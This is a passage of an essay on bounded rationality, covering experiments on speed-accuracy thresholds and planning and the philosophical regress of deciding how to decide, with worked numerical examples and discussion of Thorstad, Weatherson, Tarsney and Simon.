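e^(2az) − 1 = 2a(D + Dₚ + T₀ − z).

At z = 0.29, both sides equal about 17. If the delay grew until each trial included four seconds of non-decision time, the solution would rise to about 0.36, because extra looking would then take up a smaller part of each trial. If the dots carried no signal, the best policy would be to guess immediately.

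### Most people look for too long

Bogacz and colleagues ran two experiments at Princeton. In one, twenty people judged moving dots in five blocks of seven minutes. In the other, sixty different people judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid, in ten blocks of four minutes. The researchers paid a cent for each correct answer and promised $100 to the top earner in every group of twenty. The delay between trials was half a second, one second or two seconds. In a fourth condition, it was half a second, with another 1.5 seconds added after an error. Participants knew that the delays differed between blocks but not how long they were.

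People adjusted in the right direction when the delay was longer, taking more time and making fewer errors. But their thresholds were too high on average. In the asterisk experiment, the average threshold was significantly above the optimum in seven of the eight combinations of delay and difficulty.

The best earners came much closer to the optimum. Among participants in the asterisk experiment who earned more than the median, the average threshold differed significantly from the optimum in only one of the eight combinations. Across both experiments, the decision times of the top 30% of earners were almost exactly optimal for their error rates under the model.

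This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers selected these people by their earnings, and the optimal threshold is by definition the one that earns the most. Bogacz and colleagues reply that the prediction also relied on the drift-diffusion model, which could have been wrong, and this is a fair defence of the model. The result also shows that people can reach near-optimal thresholds, but not that the top earners were better at choosing them, since their habitual thresholds may just have happened to suit the task.

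In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) had 17 people judge the direction of moving dots in 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions, and paid them two cents per correct answer. The share of dots moving together was 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32%, and stayed the same throughout a block. After about five sessions, the participants' decision times were close to optimal at the three easier levels. Their accuracy hardly changed with practice, because they had lowered their thresholds (the amount of evidence they required before answering), which would normally produce more errors, but had also become better at seeing the motion.

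By the last sessions, participants were earning about 98% of the maximum reward rate at the three easier levels, 90% at the 4% level and 78% when there was no signal. The last figure was low partly because the researchers had not told them that some blocks contained only random motion, so they had some reason to keep looking.

Earning 98% of the maximum is also weak evidence that a person's threshold is close to optimal. In the invented example, someone with a threshold of 0.4 is nearly 40% above the optimum and still earns 98% of the maximum. At one cent per correct answer, the mistake costs half a cent a minute. The stronger finding is that the thresholds of Balci and colleagues' participants were also close to optimal at the easier levels.

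The participants probably used a single threshold for all three easier levels, although the best threshold differs slightly between them. Balci and colleagues calculate that the participants lost almost nothing by doing this, and suggest that a single threshold may even be better once we count the effort of estimating each block's difficulty and storing a threshold for it.

### Whether people adapt or are cautious by default

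If people are cautious in every task, they will look optimal in tasks that reward caution. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) suggest in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* that participants in some earlier experiments may have been near the optimum "by default, rather than by choice", because the design made a cautious policy the best one.

Their three experiments support the suspicion. They analysed 101, 182 and 58 students, who judged moving dots in 20 blocks for course credit. Every group was too cautious, though all of them came closer to the optimum over the blocks. In the first two experiments, an error added a second of waiting. In the third it did not, so the best policy was to answer faster, and the students' caution exceeded the optimum by even more. We would expect this if students were equally cautious whatever the penalty, though the comparison is between different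 groups of students.

Taylor and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they note that boredom or fatigue, rather than learning, could have lowered the thresholds over the blocks. They also excluded 91 of their 434 recruits for getting fewer than 60% of answers right. Someone who can barely see the motion does best to guess quickly, so the exclusions may have removed some people who were not cautious at all, including a few for whom guessing was optimal. Because the students received course credit rather than money, some may not have cared how many points they earned per minute.

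A better test of adaptation changes the cost of time for the same person. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, did this with four people, each of whom completed 40 sessions of more than 200 trials. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error, and saw how many points they were earning per minute. After ten sessions of stable performance, the researchers secretly introduced deadlines on some trials. If a participant missed the deadline, the trial ended, just as it did when someone blinked. The deadlines would have ended about a tenth of a participant's trials if the participant had carried on as before.

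The participants became faster and less accurate, as they should when time becomes more valuable. There were only four participants, but each completed thousands of trials, and a fixed habit of caution would not have produced the change. Such evidence bears on the adaptive matching described earlier.

Kira and colleagues also mixed easy and hard trials unpredictably, which changes the best policy. A person who is still undecided after two seconds is probably facing a hard trial, where looking longer helps little, so she should settle for less evidence as time passes. The participants' thresholds did fall during a trial, and fell faster after the change. Their policy was close to optimal, although the thresholds declined differently from person to person.

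Most earlier studies had assumed that the threshold stays constant throughout a trial. *Of monkeys and men*, a discussion of impatience in perceptual decisions, points out that this leaves unclear how close people came to the best policy, but adds that the gain from a changing threshold may be small.

### Planning and choosing a strategy

Unlike someone judging dots, the saver can choose what to think about as well as when to stop. Researchers who study planning can observe this choice by hiding information and charging people to reveal it, so that each payment stands for a step of thought.

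Suppose a person must take one of three routes. The first pays €2 for certain. Each of the other two pays €10 or loses €10 with equal probability, and she can pay €3 per route to find out which. We can compare four policies.

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Reveal nothing and take the certain €2 | €2.00 |
| Reveal one route, then choose | €3.00 |
| Reveal both routes, then choose | €2.00 |
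| Reveal one route, and the other only if the first shows a loss | **€3.50** |

Revealing both routes every time is no better than revealing nothing. The best policy is to stop as soon as €10 appears, because nothing behind the other route could be better. So an experimenter can compare the order in which people reveal information, and the point where they stop, with the optimum.

*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway et al., 2022) used a larger task of this sort, in which participants paid to reveal rewards before choosing a path. The researchers computed optimal planning strategies and found that familiar shortcuts, such as always exploring the most promising path first, are nearly optimal in some environments and poor in others. Participants adapted their planning to the environment. Their planning broadly matched the optimal model, which described it better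 than any single shortcut did, but it departed from the optimum in systematic ways.

The design makes planning easy to observe but somewhat artificial. Clicking to reveal a hidden reward differs from imagining a consequence, and people who stop clicking at a sensible point when each click has a visible price might still worry for too long when worrying uses up an evening of their own time.

People must also choose between whole methods, as the saver does when she picks a spreadsheet over a guess. In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) proposed that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on a given kind of problem and how long it will take, and then use the one that best balances performance against time. They reported that this model explained earlier findings on decision making and arithmetic better than rival accounts did, and that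 new experiments confirmed its distinctive predictions. They concluded that people gradually learn to use fallible strategies more rationally.

If this is right, a matching agent can learn her policy from experience. But a model can describe people better than its rivals even if people fall some way short of the optimum, so comparing models provides evidence about how people choose strategies and only indirect evidence about how well they choose them.

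### Costs estimated from the behaviour they explain

Researchers who find that people look for too long can conclude that people fall short of the optimum, or that the people want something the researchers left out. Perhaps the participants dislike making mistakes, even when mistakes cost them only time. We can add this to the reward rate by subtracting a penalty q for each error:

RR(q) = (1 − ER − q × ER) ÷ (DT + T₀ + D).

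In the invented dot task, a threshold of 0.4 was too high. But if q is 1.5, so that an error feels as bad as losing one and a half rewards, 0.4 is exactly the best threshold. The person's behaviour hasn't changed, but it now counts as optimal because we changed our account of what she wants. Bogacz and colleagues say that, within a certain range, any single combination of speed and accuracy is optimal for some value of q.

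The claim becomes testable if the same q has to fit several conditions. With q at 1.5, the person should raise her threshold from 0.4 to between 0.46 and 0.47 when the time spent on other things increases from two seconds to four. If she doesn't, that counts against the explanation. Her response would not test the claim if a researcher estimated a new q for the longer delay.

Bogacz and colleagues grouped participants by earnings and required one weight on accuracy to fit each group across many conditions. They compared the penalty formula with one that subtracts a weighted error rate from the reward rate itself. The second formula fitted the slowest tenth of participants much better. Its weight on accuracy was 0.15 for the top earners, 0.55 for the middle group and 1.096 for the slowest, the highest value the researchers allowed. Balci and colleagues, however, found that the penalty formula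 fitted their own data better. This difference between experiments is a little awkward for the idea that people are slow because they value accuracy.

Slow responses have other possible explanations. A person who can't judge the delays precisely can't know exactly where the best threshold is, and it is safer to aim too high. In the example, a threshold 0.1 above the optimum loses 0.4 correct answers a minute, and one 0.1 below loses 0.8. Responding slowly can also speed up learning. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports that rats gave up immediate reward by responding slowly while they were learning a task, but learned faster and came close to maximising their total reward over the whole learning period.

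One can choose between such explanations by measuring the suspected cause separately. Balci and colleagues had their participants reproduce a one-second interval many times. Participants with less consistent timing departed further from the optimal decision times, and timing consistency alone accounted for 45% of the differences between participants. That figure is uncertain because there were only 17 participants, but timing was measured in a separate task. The estimated preference for accuracy also predicted the departures, as expected, since the researchers had calculated it from those same departures.

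Most of the experiments on dots fix in advance how much reward people lose by taking longer, since the experimenter sets the rewards and delays. The task in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* also does this, by giving people 600 steps per block, deducting one for each piece of evidence, and paying them for the coins they collect. Planning experiments can do the same by charging people to reveal information. In all these cases a researcher can compute the optimum for the stated rewards before seeing how anyone behaves, and people can fail to match it.

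Even when an experiment sets a price on thinking, participants may also find it tiring or dull. Icard describes verdicts about the best way to proceed as conditional on what it means for things to go well and on the agent's limits. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can establish what is best by that standard, but not that the participant accepts the standard. For example, a participant who is happy to give up half a cent a minute to avoid the sound of her own mistakes has not necessarily miscalculated.

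### What a match reveals about the process

Even when a person's evidence threshold is close to the best one, we don't know how she arrived at it. She might have calculated it, adjusted it by trial and error, or brought a habit to the laboratory that happened to suit the task.

Calculation is the least likely of these. Participants would have needed to know the length of the delays and the clarity of the signal to solve the equation for the best threshold, and the researchers told them neither. Bogacz and colleagues think people most likely try a threshold, notice how quickly the rewards come and adjust. Among participants with above-median earnings, the difference in response times between long and short delays appeared and levelled off within about 20 trials of the start of a block. That is fast for trial and error. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people needed between 100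 and 200 trials, so the participants here may have relied partly on what they had learned in other blocks or outside the laboratory.

Changing the conditions, as Kira and colleagues did, can rule out a fixed habit. It doesn't distinguish as well between an agent who adjusts by feel and one who reasons about the change, because both would speed up. The films of fielders running to catch a ball have the same limitation, since different processes could produce the same run.

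The drift-diffusion model can also misdescribe how people decide. One participant in the asterisk experiment told the researchers that when a grid was hard to judge, "I will roughly count each row", and took up to nine seconds to answer. This participant had switched to another method, but the model represents the slow answers as extreme caution, with a very high threshold. Whether switching was a good decision depends on how much more accurate the counting was, which we can't infer from the threshold.

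## Arguments that the higher levels do no harm

A person can stop watching the dots at nearly the right moment without ever having asked whether stopping by feel is a good method. Several writers argue that she can safely ignore such questions. Whether they are right depends on whether the regress is one of calculating the best method, describing all the agent's options, or justifying her way of deciding. Thorstad cites Holly Smith's *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991) as a discussion of what the problem could be.

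### Falling returns

The simplest argument is that higher-level thinking soon stops being worth the effort. Suppose a saver can name a sum at once, and count the result as 0. She can also deliberate at one or more levels of Thorstad's hierarchy, by working out a sum, choosing a procedure for working it out, and so on. The effort at each level counts as a loss of 3, and the gains from successive levels are 8, 4, 2 and so on, halving each time.

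| Levels of deliberation | Gain from the last level added | Total gain | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 | **6** |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 15.75 | 18 | −2.25 |

Two levels are best. The total gain can never exceed 16, while the costs keep growing, so a saver who went up six levels would have done better to pick an amount without thinking.

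If the gains did not fall, there might be no best number of levels. If every level gained 4, for example, each would add 1 to her net result. One more level would always be better, and if she kept adding levels she would never save anything.

It is hard to see how this could happen with real savings, because deliberation can improve her result by at most the difference between the best sum and the one she would have named at once. If that difference is 16 and every level costs at least 3, six levels cost at least 18, which is more than they could gain her, however the gains are spread across the levels. The best number of levels is therefore between zero and five. This argument assumes only that the possible gain is limited and that every level has a minimum cost.

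A steady fall in the gains matters if the saver wants a simple rule for when to stop. Suppose the gains are 2, 2, 10 and then nothing, perhaps because all her usual procedures are poor and she finds a good one only by questioning how she looks for them. Three levels would leave her with 14 − 9 = 5. But the first level alone loses 1, so if her rule were to stop before the first level with no net gain, she would not deliberate at all and would get 0.

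She may also not know the gains. Suppose she knows that they halve at each level but not whether the first is 8 or 2, which are equally likely. One level leaves her with 5 if the first gain is 8 and −1 if it is 2, for an average of 2. Two levels leave her with 6 or −3, for an average of 1.5. One level is her best policy, although she would never choose it if she knew the first gain. She would then use two levels if it was 8 and none if it was 2, for an average of 3. Knowing the first gain would therefore raise her average by 1, but if finding it out takes another level of deliberation, that level reduces her total by 3.

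So an agent who does not know the gains can still have a best policy, though identifying it would take effort beyond what the table counts. Going up the levels without end is therefore a bad policy when returns fall, but knowing that returns fall is not enough to know where to stop.

*Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris, 2021) discusses a related regress, in which a person is unsure which principle to act on, then unsure how to choose between principles, and so on. One proposal, which Harris takes from Michael Zimmerman, is to reason up the levels until one reaches the limits of one's understanding. Harris accepts that an official whose environmental policy will affect millions of people should deliberate for a long time, but he objects that the proposal is far too demanding in other cases.

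In one example, a man called Baxter is walking to an important presentation, exactly on time, when he sees a five-cent coin. Picking it up might take two seconds, equivalent to earning $90 an hour, but it would also distract him. Harris finds it unclear whether Baxter should take the coin, but obvious that he should not sit down and reason about it until he is late. The limit on the stakes leads to the same conclusion, since deliberation at any level is not worthwhile if it takes more than five cents' worth of his time.

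Harris proposes that we count further deliberation as one of the options in every decision. At each moment, Baxter can take the coin, walk on or keep thinking, and he should do the best he can in that moment, even if he is still uncertain. He does not have to solve the higher-level problems before acting, so the regress of calculation does not start. But Harris concedes that another regress might begin if someone does not accept this principle, and that neither his proposal nor its rivals would help with it.

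### Assessing each level separately

Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, is to compare actions with other actions, methods of deliberation with other methods, and ways of choosing methods with other ways of choosing them. At each level, the rational option is the one with the highest expected value.

Thorstad gives the example of a traveller who books a hotel by satisficing. She wants a room within five miles of her conference, so she passes over an excellent one for $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Suppose, to add some figures, that the excellent room is worth 90 to her and the other 70. If we measure effort on the same scale, comparing every room would have taken 30 and satisficing took 5. Satisficing left her with 65 and a full comparison would have left her with 60, so she used the better method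 but booked the worse room. Thorstad concludes that she deliberated rationally and acted irrationally. These verdicts can differ because the effort of deliberating counts when we compare methods but not when we compare rooms.

The same separation helps with the regress. A room's value does not depend on how anyone chose it. A method's value depends on the resources it uses and the rooms it leads to, and the value of a way of choosing methods depends on the resources it uses and the methods it leads to. Each level depends only on the levels below, so we can start with the rooms and work upwards as far as we like. Thorstad holds that each problem is well posed by itself and that nobody needs to solve them all together. It would not matter if the verdicts about rules never settled, as in Mongin's model.

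An action can be the best one available even if nobody can list all the ways of choosing how to choose it. This point mainly answers the regress of description. Thorstad adds that people probably face only the first few levels. Further up, they may be unable to respond to the relevant considerations, or they may respond so automatically that the response no longer counts as something they do as rational agents. If someone does face a twelfth level, it may be rational to do nothing there, because any deliberation at that level would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

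People also do not have to think explicitly about the higher levels they do face. According to a view of metacognition that Thorstad cites as increasingly popular, people choose between methods largely by attending to feelings that arise while they think, such as a feeling that something is wrong with an answer. A person can respond to such a feeling without forming beliefs about her methods or calculating which is best.

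### The bat and the ball

Many theorists of limited rationality hold instead that an action is rational if it results from a rational process. This view goes back to Simon's idea of procedural rationality. Thorstad calls it the way of indirection and tests it on a well-known puzzle.

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many highly intelligent people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. A common explanation is that people simplify the puzzle by treating "$1.00 more than" as "$1.00".

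Thorstad argues that people who get this puzzle wrong need not be supervising their own thinking badly. They take longer over it than over a version without the trap, and they feel less sure of their answers, which suggests that they notice the risk of error. They could avoid every such mistake only by overriding every quick answer, which would waste effort whenever the quick answer was correct. When researchers change the numbers, people tend not to make the mistake, so their policy for when to check seems to let few errors through.

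Thorstad wants to say that this policy is rational, but that the reasoning it allowed and the resulting answer are irrational. An indirect theory rules this out, because it implies that the answer is rational if it came from rational supervision. The same problem arises if someone makes a small bet that the ball costs 10 cents.

A defender of indirection could reply that the answer is false but not irrational. Thorstad observes that people often withdraw such answers when someone points out the error, but people also withdraw reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false. Harris describes a man, Toby, whose evidence supports the false belief that water will put out burning oil. Toby would presumably change his mind if corrected, but that would not show that he had been irrational.

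Toby lacked information he needed, whereas the puzzle contains everything required to solve it. The two theories disagree about whether it is irrational to leave information unused when following a sensible policy for checking, so the puzzle works better as an illustration of Thorstad's view than as a proof of it.

### Settling for good enough

Others have tried to stop the regress by lowering the standard. Elster advised people to stop deliberating at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects to this as a method because people often deliberate about how to satisfice. One might try to rescue the advice by treating "good enough" as the standard of correctness. The saver would then be rational as long as her sum was satisfactory, however she arrived at it, and she would not need to find the best method.

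Thorstad answers that acting without deliberation does not guarantee a satisfactory result either. He also thinks the lower standard permits too much. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a woman who could sell her house for a higher price with no delay or added uncertainty, but declines because a lower price satisfies her. She acts rationally by the lower standard. Thorstad finds it hard to see how she could rationally turn down free money, which she could at least give to charity. He suspects that if her choice seems sensible, it is because we have trouble imagining a higher price with no drawbacks.

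### Whether the agent gets an overall verdict

Thorstad judges the hotel guest's method and her booking separately and gives no rule for combining the two verdicts. The guest might reasonably ask whether she was rational overall.

She hardly needs an answer when she is planning. She cannot decide to satisfice and also make sure of getting the better room, because making sure would take the extra effort that satisficing avoids. She can choose only between a method that leaves her with 65 and one that leaves her with 60. The evaluation of each method already includes both the thinking and the booking.

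An overall verdict matters more when other people have to respond to what an agent did. Thorstad describes a mother so preoccupied with work and with paying for food, electricity and her children's education that she borrows too much. She cannot repay the loan, and her family is evicted. He holds that she divided her attention rationally but borrowed irrationally, and that her family can blame her for the loan. An opponent might deny that someone who thought as well as she could in the circumstances is to blame.

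Now suppose officials believe society should house people who lose their homes, unless they lose them through their own irrational choices. The officials should house her if they judge how she divided her attention, but may leave her homeless if they judge the loan. Thorstad recommends emphasizing the process at least as much as the action in most contexts. But he presents this as advice about which questions to ask, so the officials still need a reason to base their decision on one verdict rather than the other.

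This gap does not restart the regress. The mother's action and her division of attention have each received a definite verdict, and neither verdict depended on the other. Level separation is also incompatible with the premise that made the regress of justification vicious, namely that a choice gets its justification from a justified choice one level up. Someone who accepts that premise will want an argument against it, and Thorstad's main one is the bat and ball puzzle.

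### Infinitely many available reasons

Another response accepts that justification requires an endless chain but denies that this is a problem. It comes from the theory of knowledge, where beliefs face a similar regress. *Infinite regress in decision theory, philosophy of science, and formal epistemology* (Peijnenburg and Wenmackers, 2014) introduces a journal issue on both kinds of regress.

According to Klein's infinitism, a person is provisionally justified in a belief when there is an infinite, non-repeating chain of reasons for it, as Podlaskowski and Smith (2009) explain in *Infinitism and epistemic normativity*. Most theorists of knowledge instead end the chain at beliefs that need no further support or let beliefs support one another. Nobody could think through infinitely many reasons, but Klein requires only that they be available. Similarly, someone who can add has the answers to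 infinitely many sums available to her, though she will work out only some of them.

Applied to decisions, this would mean that the saver is justified in using her spreadsheet if she has a further reason available whenever her friend asks for one. She would not have to go through the reasons before using it, and would spend time on them only when she gave them. A matching agent could then be justified at every level without carrying out an infinite series of calculations.

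However, the saver probably does not have so many reasons. She may know that spreadsheets have served her well, and perhaps that past success has been a good guide to choosing methods. But she has no record of how her fifth-level choices turned out, probably because she has never made any. She could say "it has worked before" at every level, but at most levels she would have no evidence. Nothing supplies her with facts about which ways of deciding work in the way that the rules of addition supply an answer to every sum.

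The meaning of "available" is also unclear when reasons take effort to obtain. Suppose an evening of research would show the saver that the spreadsheet is her best method, but the evening is worth more to her than anything she could gain from the research. The reason is available in the sense that she could get it, but she would be foolish to do so. If such reasons count, her justification rests partly on facts that she has good reason never to look up. If they don't, her chain probably ends after a step or two. A theory of how much to deliberate has to account for the effort of obtaining reasons, even if a theory of belief can perhaps ignore it.

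### Chains in which distant links fade

Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have studied chains in which each item makes the next one probable rather than certain. In such a chain, links can matter less the more distant they are.

For example, suppose that a day is dry with a probability of 90% if the day before was dry, and 30% if it was wet. If yesterday was dry with probability p, then today is dry with probability

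0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

We can apply this formula repeatedly to see how much the weather on an earlier day tells us about today.

| Days back | Chance that today is dry if that day was dry | Chance that today is dry if that day was wet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 58.8% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 74.5% |

Yesterday's weather makes a difference of 60 percentage points, but the weather ten days ago makes a difference of less than one. If the chain goes back forever, the chance that today is dry is 75%, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. This figure comes from the 90% and the 30% that connect each day with the next, so it does not depend on a first day. In this respect the chain is unlike Anne's bag of sugar, which each lender could only pass on. But the links have to be imperfect. If each day's weather repeated the previous day's,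 the weather ten days ago would matter as much as yesterday's. Someone can also still ask what justifies the 90% and the 30%.

The same mathematics applies to the results of decisions. Suppose the saver has a 90% chance of choosing a good sum if her procedure is good and a 30% chance if it is bad, and that the same probabilities link each higher level to the one below it. Then a good procedure raises her chance of a good sum by 60 percentage points, a good way of selecting procedures raises it by 36, and the next two levels raise it by about 22 and 13. If a good sum is worth €100 more to her than a bad one, getting the tenth level right is worth about 60 cents. Fading influence would explain why the returns to higher-level thinking fall, which was only an assumption in the savings example.

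However, the time and money spent on deliberation do not shrink at higher levels, so the choices made there are harmless only if the saver spends little on them or skips them. If she decides at the fourth level to spend a month comparing ways of choosing, she loses the whole month, however little it affects her sum. At €20 a level, ten levels of deliberation cost her €200 and improve the result by at most €100.

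Fading influence gives the saver a partial justification to offer her friend. She can say that poor habits at some remote level hardly affect how well she saves. But this assumes that the links between levels are as weak throughout as they are in the example, and nobody has measured them.

### Lipman's complete list

Lipman answers the regress of description with a mathematical proof about the agent's list of options, which keeps growing because each way of resolving his doubts raises new doubts. Going through all the finite levels is not always enough, because the agent might use a procedure that takes one calculation from each of them and so belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the series transfinitely, adding a further level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and so on. He proves that the list eventually stops growing if there is some limit, even an infinite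 one, on how many aspects of his uncertainty the agent can learn about from a single calculation. The list then includes every way the agent has of resolving his doubts about the options on it, and Lipman assumes that the agent picks the option he perceives as best. Harris objects that some solutions to his own regress would require Baxter to calculate the limit of an infinite sequence before picking up a coin, but Lipman leaves that work to the modeller. However, his proof shows that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it, and no procedure on the list can resolve the agent's doubts about that same procedure. Lipman also allows that the agent's perception may be seriously flawed, so an agent who picks what he perceives as best may still deliberate badly, and the proof does not show that he is justified in deciding as he does.

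## Whether rationality requires justification at every level

The saver may be unable to tell her friend why a track record is a good guide to choosing methods. Whether this makes her less rational depends on what we demand of a rational agent, and people often confuse two demands. The demand for reasons is that an agent must be able to justify the method she uses. The demand for acceptance is that a norm, a rule that permits some choices and prohibits others, binds an agent only if she accepts it.

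A carpenter who believes in measuring twice, but has no idea why it helps, accepts a norm he cannot justify. The norm can bind him under the demand for acceptance, but under the demand for reasons he should not rely on it. Conversely, a friend could insist that the saver justify her spreadsheet even if she sees no need to, which would impose the demand for reasons on someone who does not accept it.

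Either demand can start a regress. The demand for reasons leads to the regress of justification. If the saver doubts a norm, she may need a further norm for acting under doubt, and she can doubt that norm too.

### Guidance, luck and blame

The demand that a person accept a norm is attractive because it is hard to see how the norm could guide them otherwise. In *Should You Look Before You Leap?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Andrew Sepielli imagines an adviser, Tim, who offers a rule for acting under moral doubt. If his listener doubts that rule, Tim can offer a rule about the rule, but then the two rules may conflict.

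The opposite view is that the correct norms bind us whatever we think of them. Weatherson (2019) defends this view for both action and belief in *Normative Externalism*. Russell (2020), reviewing the book, complains that the view gives no guidance and cites Weatherson's own example of Zania. Pranksters will prank Vicky and a hundred other people unless Zania pranks Vicky herself. If only consequences matter, Zania should do it, but she may worry that this would treat Vicky as a mere means. Weatherson answers that she should do it if consequentialism is true and refrain if the rival theory is true. This helps Zania no more than "use the best method" helps a saver who doesn't know which method is best. Russell prefers the norm "do the best you can", but wonders whether that gives any guidance either.

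The demand for reasons is attractive because it seems to exclude luck. A saver who grabs the nearest method will sometimes get the best one without being able to say why it is good. But people can give bad justifications for good methods. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, describes two economics students, Ross and Rachel, whose exam asks how an earthquake will affect several markets. Both quickly choose a suitable model, which assumes that everyone is perfectly rational. Rachel knows that this assumption is false but could explain sensibly why the model is still useful. Ross thinks that the assumption is true and that the model would be useless otherwise. He has a justification, but he is lucky that it led him to the right model. To exclude him, we would have to require a correct justification, and whether a justification is correct does not depend only on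 what the agent thinks.

Praise and blame also seem to depend on the agent's point of view, but Weatherson (2014) concludes in *Running Risks Morally* that sincerely accepting a bad norm does not make it all right to follow it. In one of his cases, Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant that has received bad supplies that day, and her spouse falls ill. She has no reason to reproach herself. In another, Hannibal, a 1950s father, saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, and sincerely thinks this is right. He should feel guilty when he sees his mistake, even though he, like Hannah, acted well by his own beliefs.

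Russell thinks people are blameless if they do the best they can with the evidence they have and should have. He could reply that Hannibal did not do his best, because the unfairness was in plain view. But this reply also appeals to evidence that Hannibal should have considered, whether or not he saw any need to.

### Skilled thinking

If rationality required reasons at every level, much skilled thinking would be irrational. Weatherson's 2017 paper describes chess players whose thinking we can rank even though they all make the same excellent move. One notices an appealing reply and works out, after careful thought, that it will fail. Another never notices the reply and has no answer when her opponent plays it. A third starts her analysis by considering a recipe for rice pudding.

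The careful player could probably explain why the reply fails. She is less likely to know why she thought of it at the right moment, and she did not first decide to think of it. If we could assess how people decide, but could assess only what they decide to do, every decision would need another before it. Weatherson therefore concludes that we can assess things people do not decide to do, such as forgetting a friend's birthday.

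What comes to mind is often a matter of skill. Weatherson describes Suzy, who has to say whether a party will go well. The host is good at parties, but Jack tends to ruin them when he comes. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and answers that the party will be a success. Thinking of Jack was clever, and checking for an alien invasion would have been silly. She could not have gone through every possible complication to decide which ones to consider, because there are too many.

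Being able to justify a method does not give someone this skill. Another of Weatherson's characters, Bob, is stuck on a puzzle about functions of rational numbers. He knows that restating such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers often helps, and would say so at once if anyone asked. But nobody asks and the idea never occurs to him, so he fails to solve the puzzle even though he could have defended the right method.

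Weatherson argues that a skill doesn't restart the regress by needing something else to put it to use, because skills are dispositions. When someone strikes a string that is disposed to sound middle C, nothing has to come between the blow and the note. Likewise, a saver who is disposed to think longer about larger sums need not first decide to apply that disposition. A critic could accept this but say that Weatherson has described intelligence, whereas rationality requires reasons. The critic would then have to call the careful chess player irrational, or at least not rational, in the part of her thinking that sets her apart from the others.

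### Simon on good procedures

Simon's account of procedural rationality gives another way to describe what the chess players do differently. In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976), he called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". For example, if we want the cheapest diet that contains enough protein and vitamins, a substantive theory identifies the diet, while a procedural theory evaluates ways of finding it.

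Even when a best answer exists, it may be practically impossible to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 towns has 181,440 possible trips to choose from, and with 20 towns he has about 61 quadrillion. Simon saw no point in prescribing the best solution when no procedure can find it with acceptable effort. He wanted a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. He reported that expert chess players seldom consider as many as a hundred branches before a move. They recognise patterns from past games and stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

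Good behaviour can also come from poor deliberation. Simon describes experiments in which people predict a random series that is 70% Xs and 30% Os. They would be right 70% of the time if they always said X, but most look for patterns and say X about 70% of the time, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Someone who always said X because she liked the letter would do better without giving the problem any thought.

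Simon did not require agents to be able to justify their procedures. He regarded computational mathematics, which compares methods by the time or effort they need, as a theory of what makes procedures rational. A method takes the same number of steps whatever its user thinks of it. We can therefore judge how an agent decides without requiring her to accept the norms we use.

### Doubt at every level

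In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that some norm must bind agents whether or not they accept it. He calls a norm internal if it applies to an agent only when she has suitable beliefs about it, such as more than 50% confidence that it is correct. Internalism is the view that all true norms of rationality are internal, while externalism is the view that at least one of them binds an agent whatever she believes about it.

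Norms also come in orders. A first-order norm specifies what an agent should do given her beliefs about ordinary facts. A second-order norm also depends on her doubts about what is right or worth doing, a third-order norm on her doubts about second-order norms, and so on. These doubts are hard to settle at the second order, as an example in *Running Risks Morally* shows. An agent divides her confidence among three moral theories, X, Y and Z, which assign the following values to three acts. An act is permissible under a theory if the theory assigns it a value of zero or more.

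| Act | X (50% likely) | Y (10%) | Z (40%) | Chance that the act is permissible | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | **60%** | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | **−1** |

One philosopher advises her to choose the act that is most likely to be permissible, which is B. Another advises her to choose the act with the highest average value, which is D. (Weatherson mistakenly gives D an average of −2, but this does not affect the ranking.) She decides to avoid any act that either philosopher ranks last, which excludes both B and D, so she does C. In the story, the right act is a fourth one, which she considers horrible.

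Tarsney turns this kind of doubt into an argument against internalism. In slightly simplified form, it runs as follows.

1. An agent may choose an option only if some true norm permits it and her beliefs bring her under that norm.
2. If internalism is true and she gives some credence to a rival norm of the same order that prohibits the option, her beliefs bring her under the permissive norm only if a true higher-order norm also permits the option, given her doubts, and her beliefs bring her under that norm as well.
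3. A reasonable agent has some doubt at every order about whether any given option is permissible.
4. So if internalism is true, a reasonable agent may never choose anything.
5. But reasonable agents can sometimes choose rationally.
6. So internalism is false.

An internalist could reply that the doubts eventually stop mattering. Trammell (2021) proves that under certain conditions the verdicts at successive orders converge. In an invented example, one first-order norm values an option at 0 and another values it at 10. Two second-order norms average these values with different weights and get 3 and 7, and two third-order norms average the results with the same weights and get 4.2 and 5.8. If every norm values the only alternative at 4, both third-order norms favor the original option, as do all higher-order norms. But convergence depends on each norm compromising between the values below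 it, and Tarsney objects that some widely discussed norms do not, such as following whichever moral theory one finds most likely.

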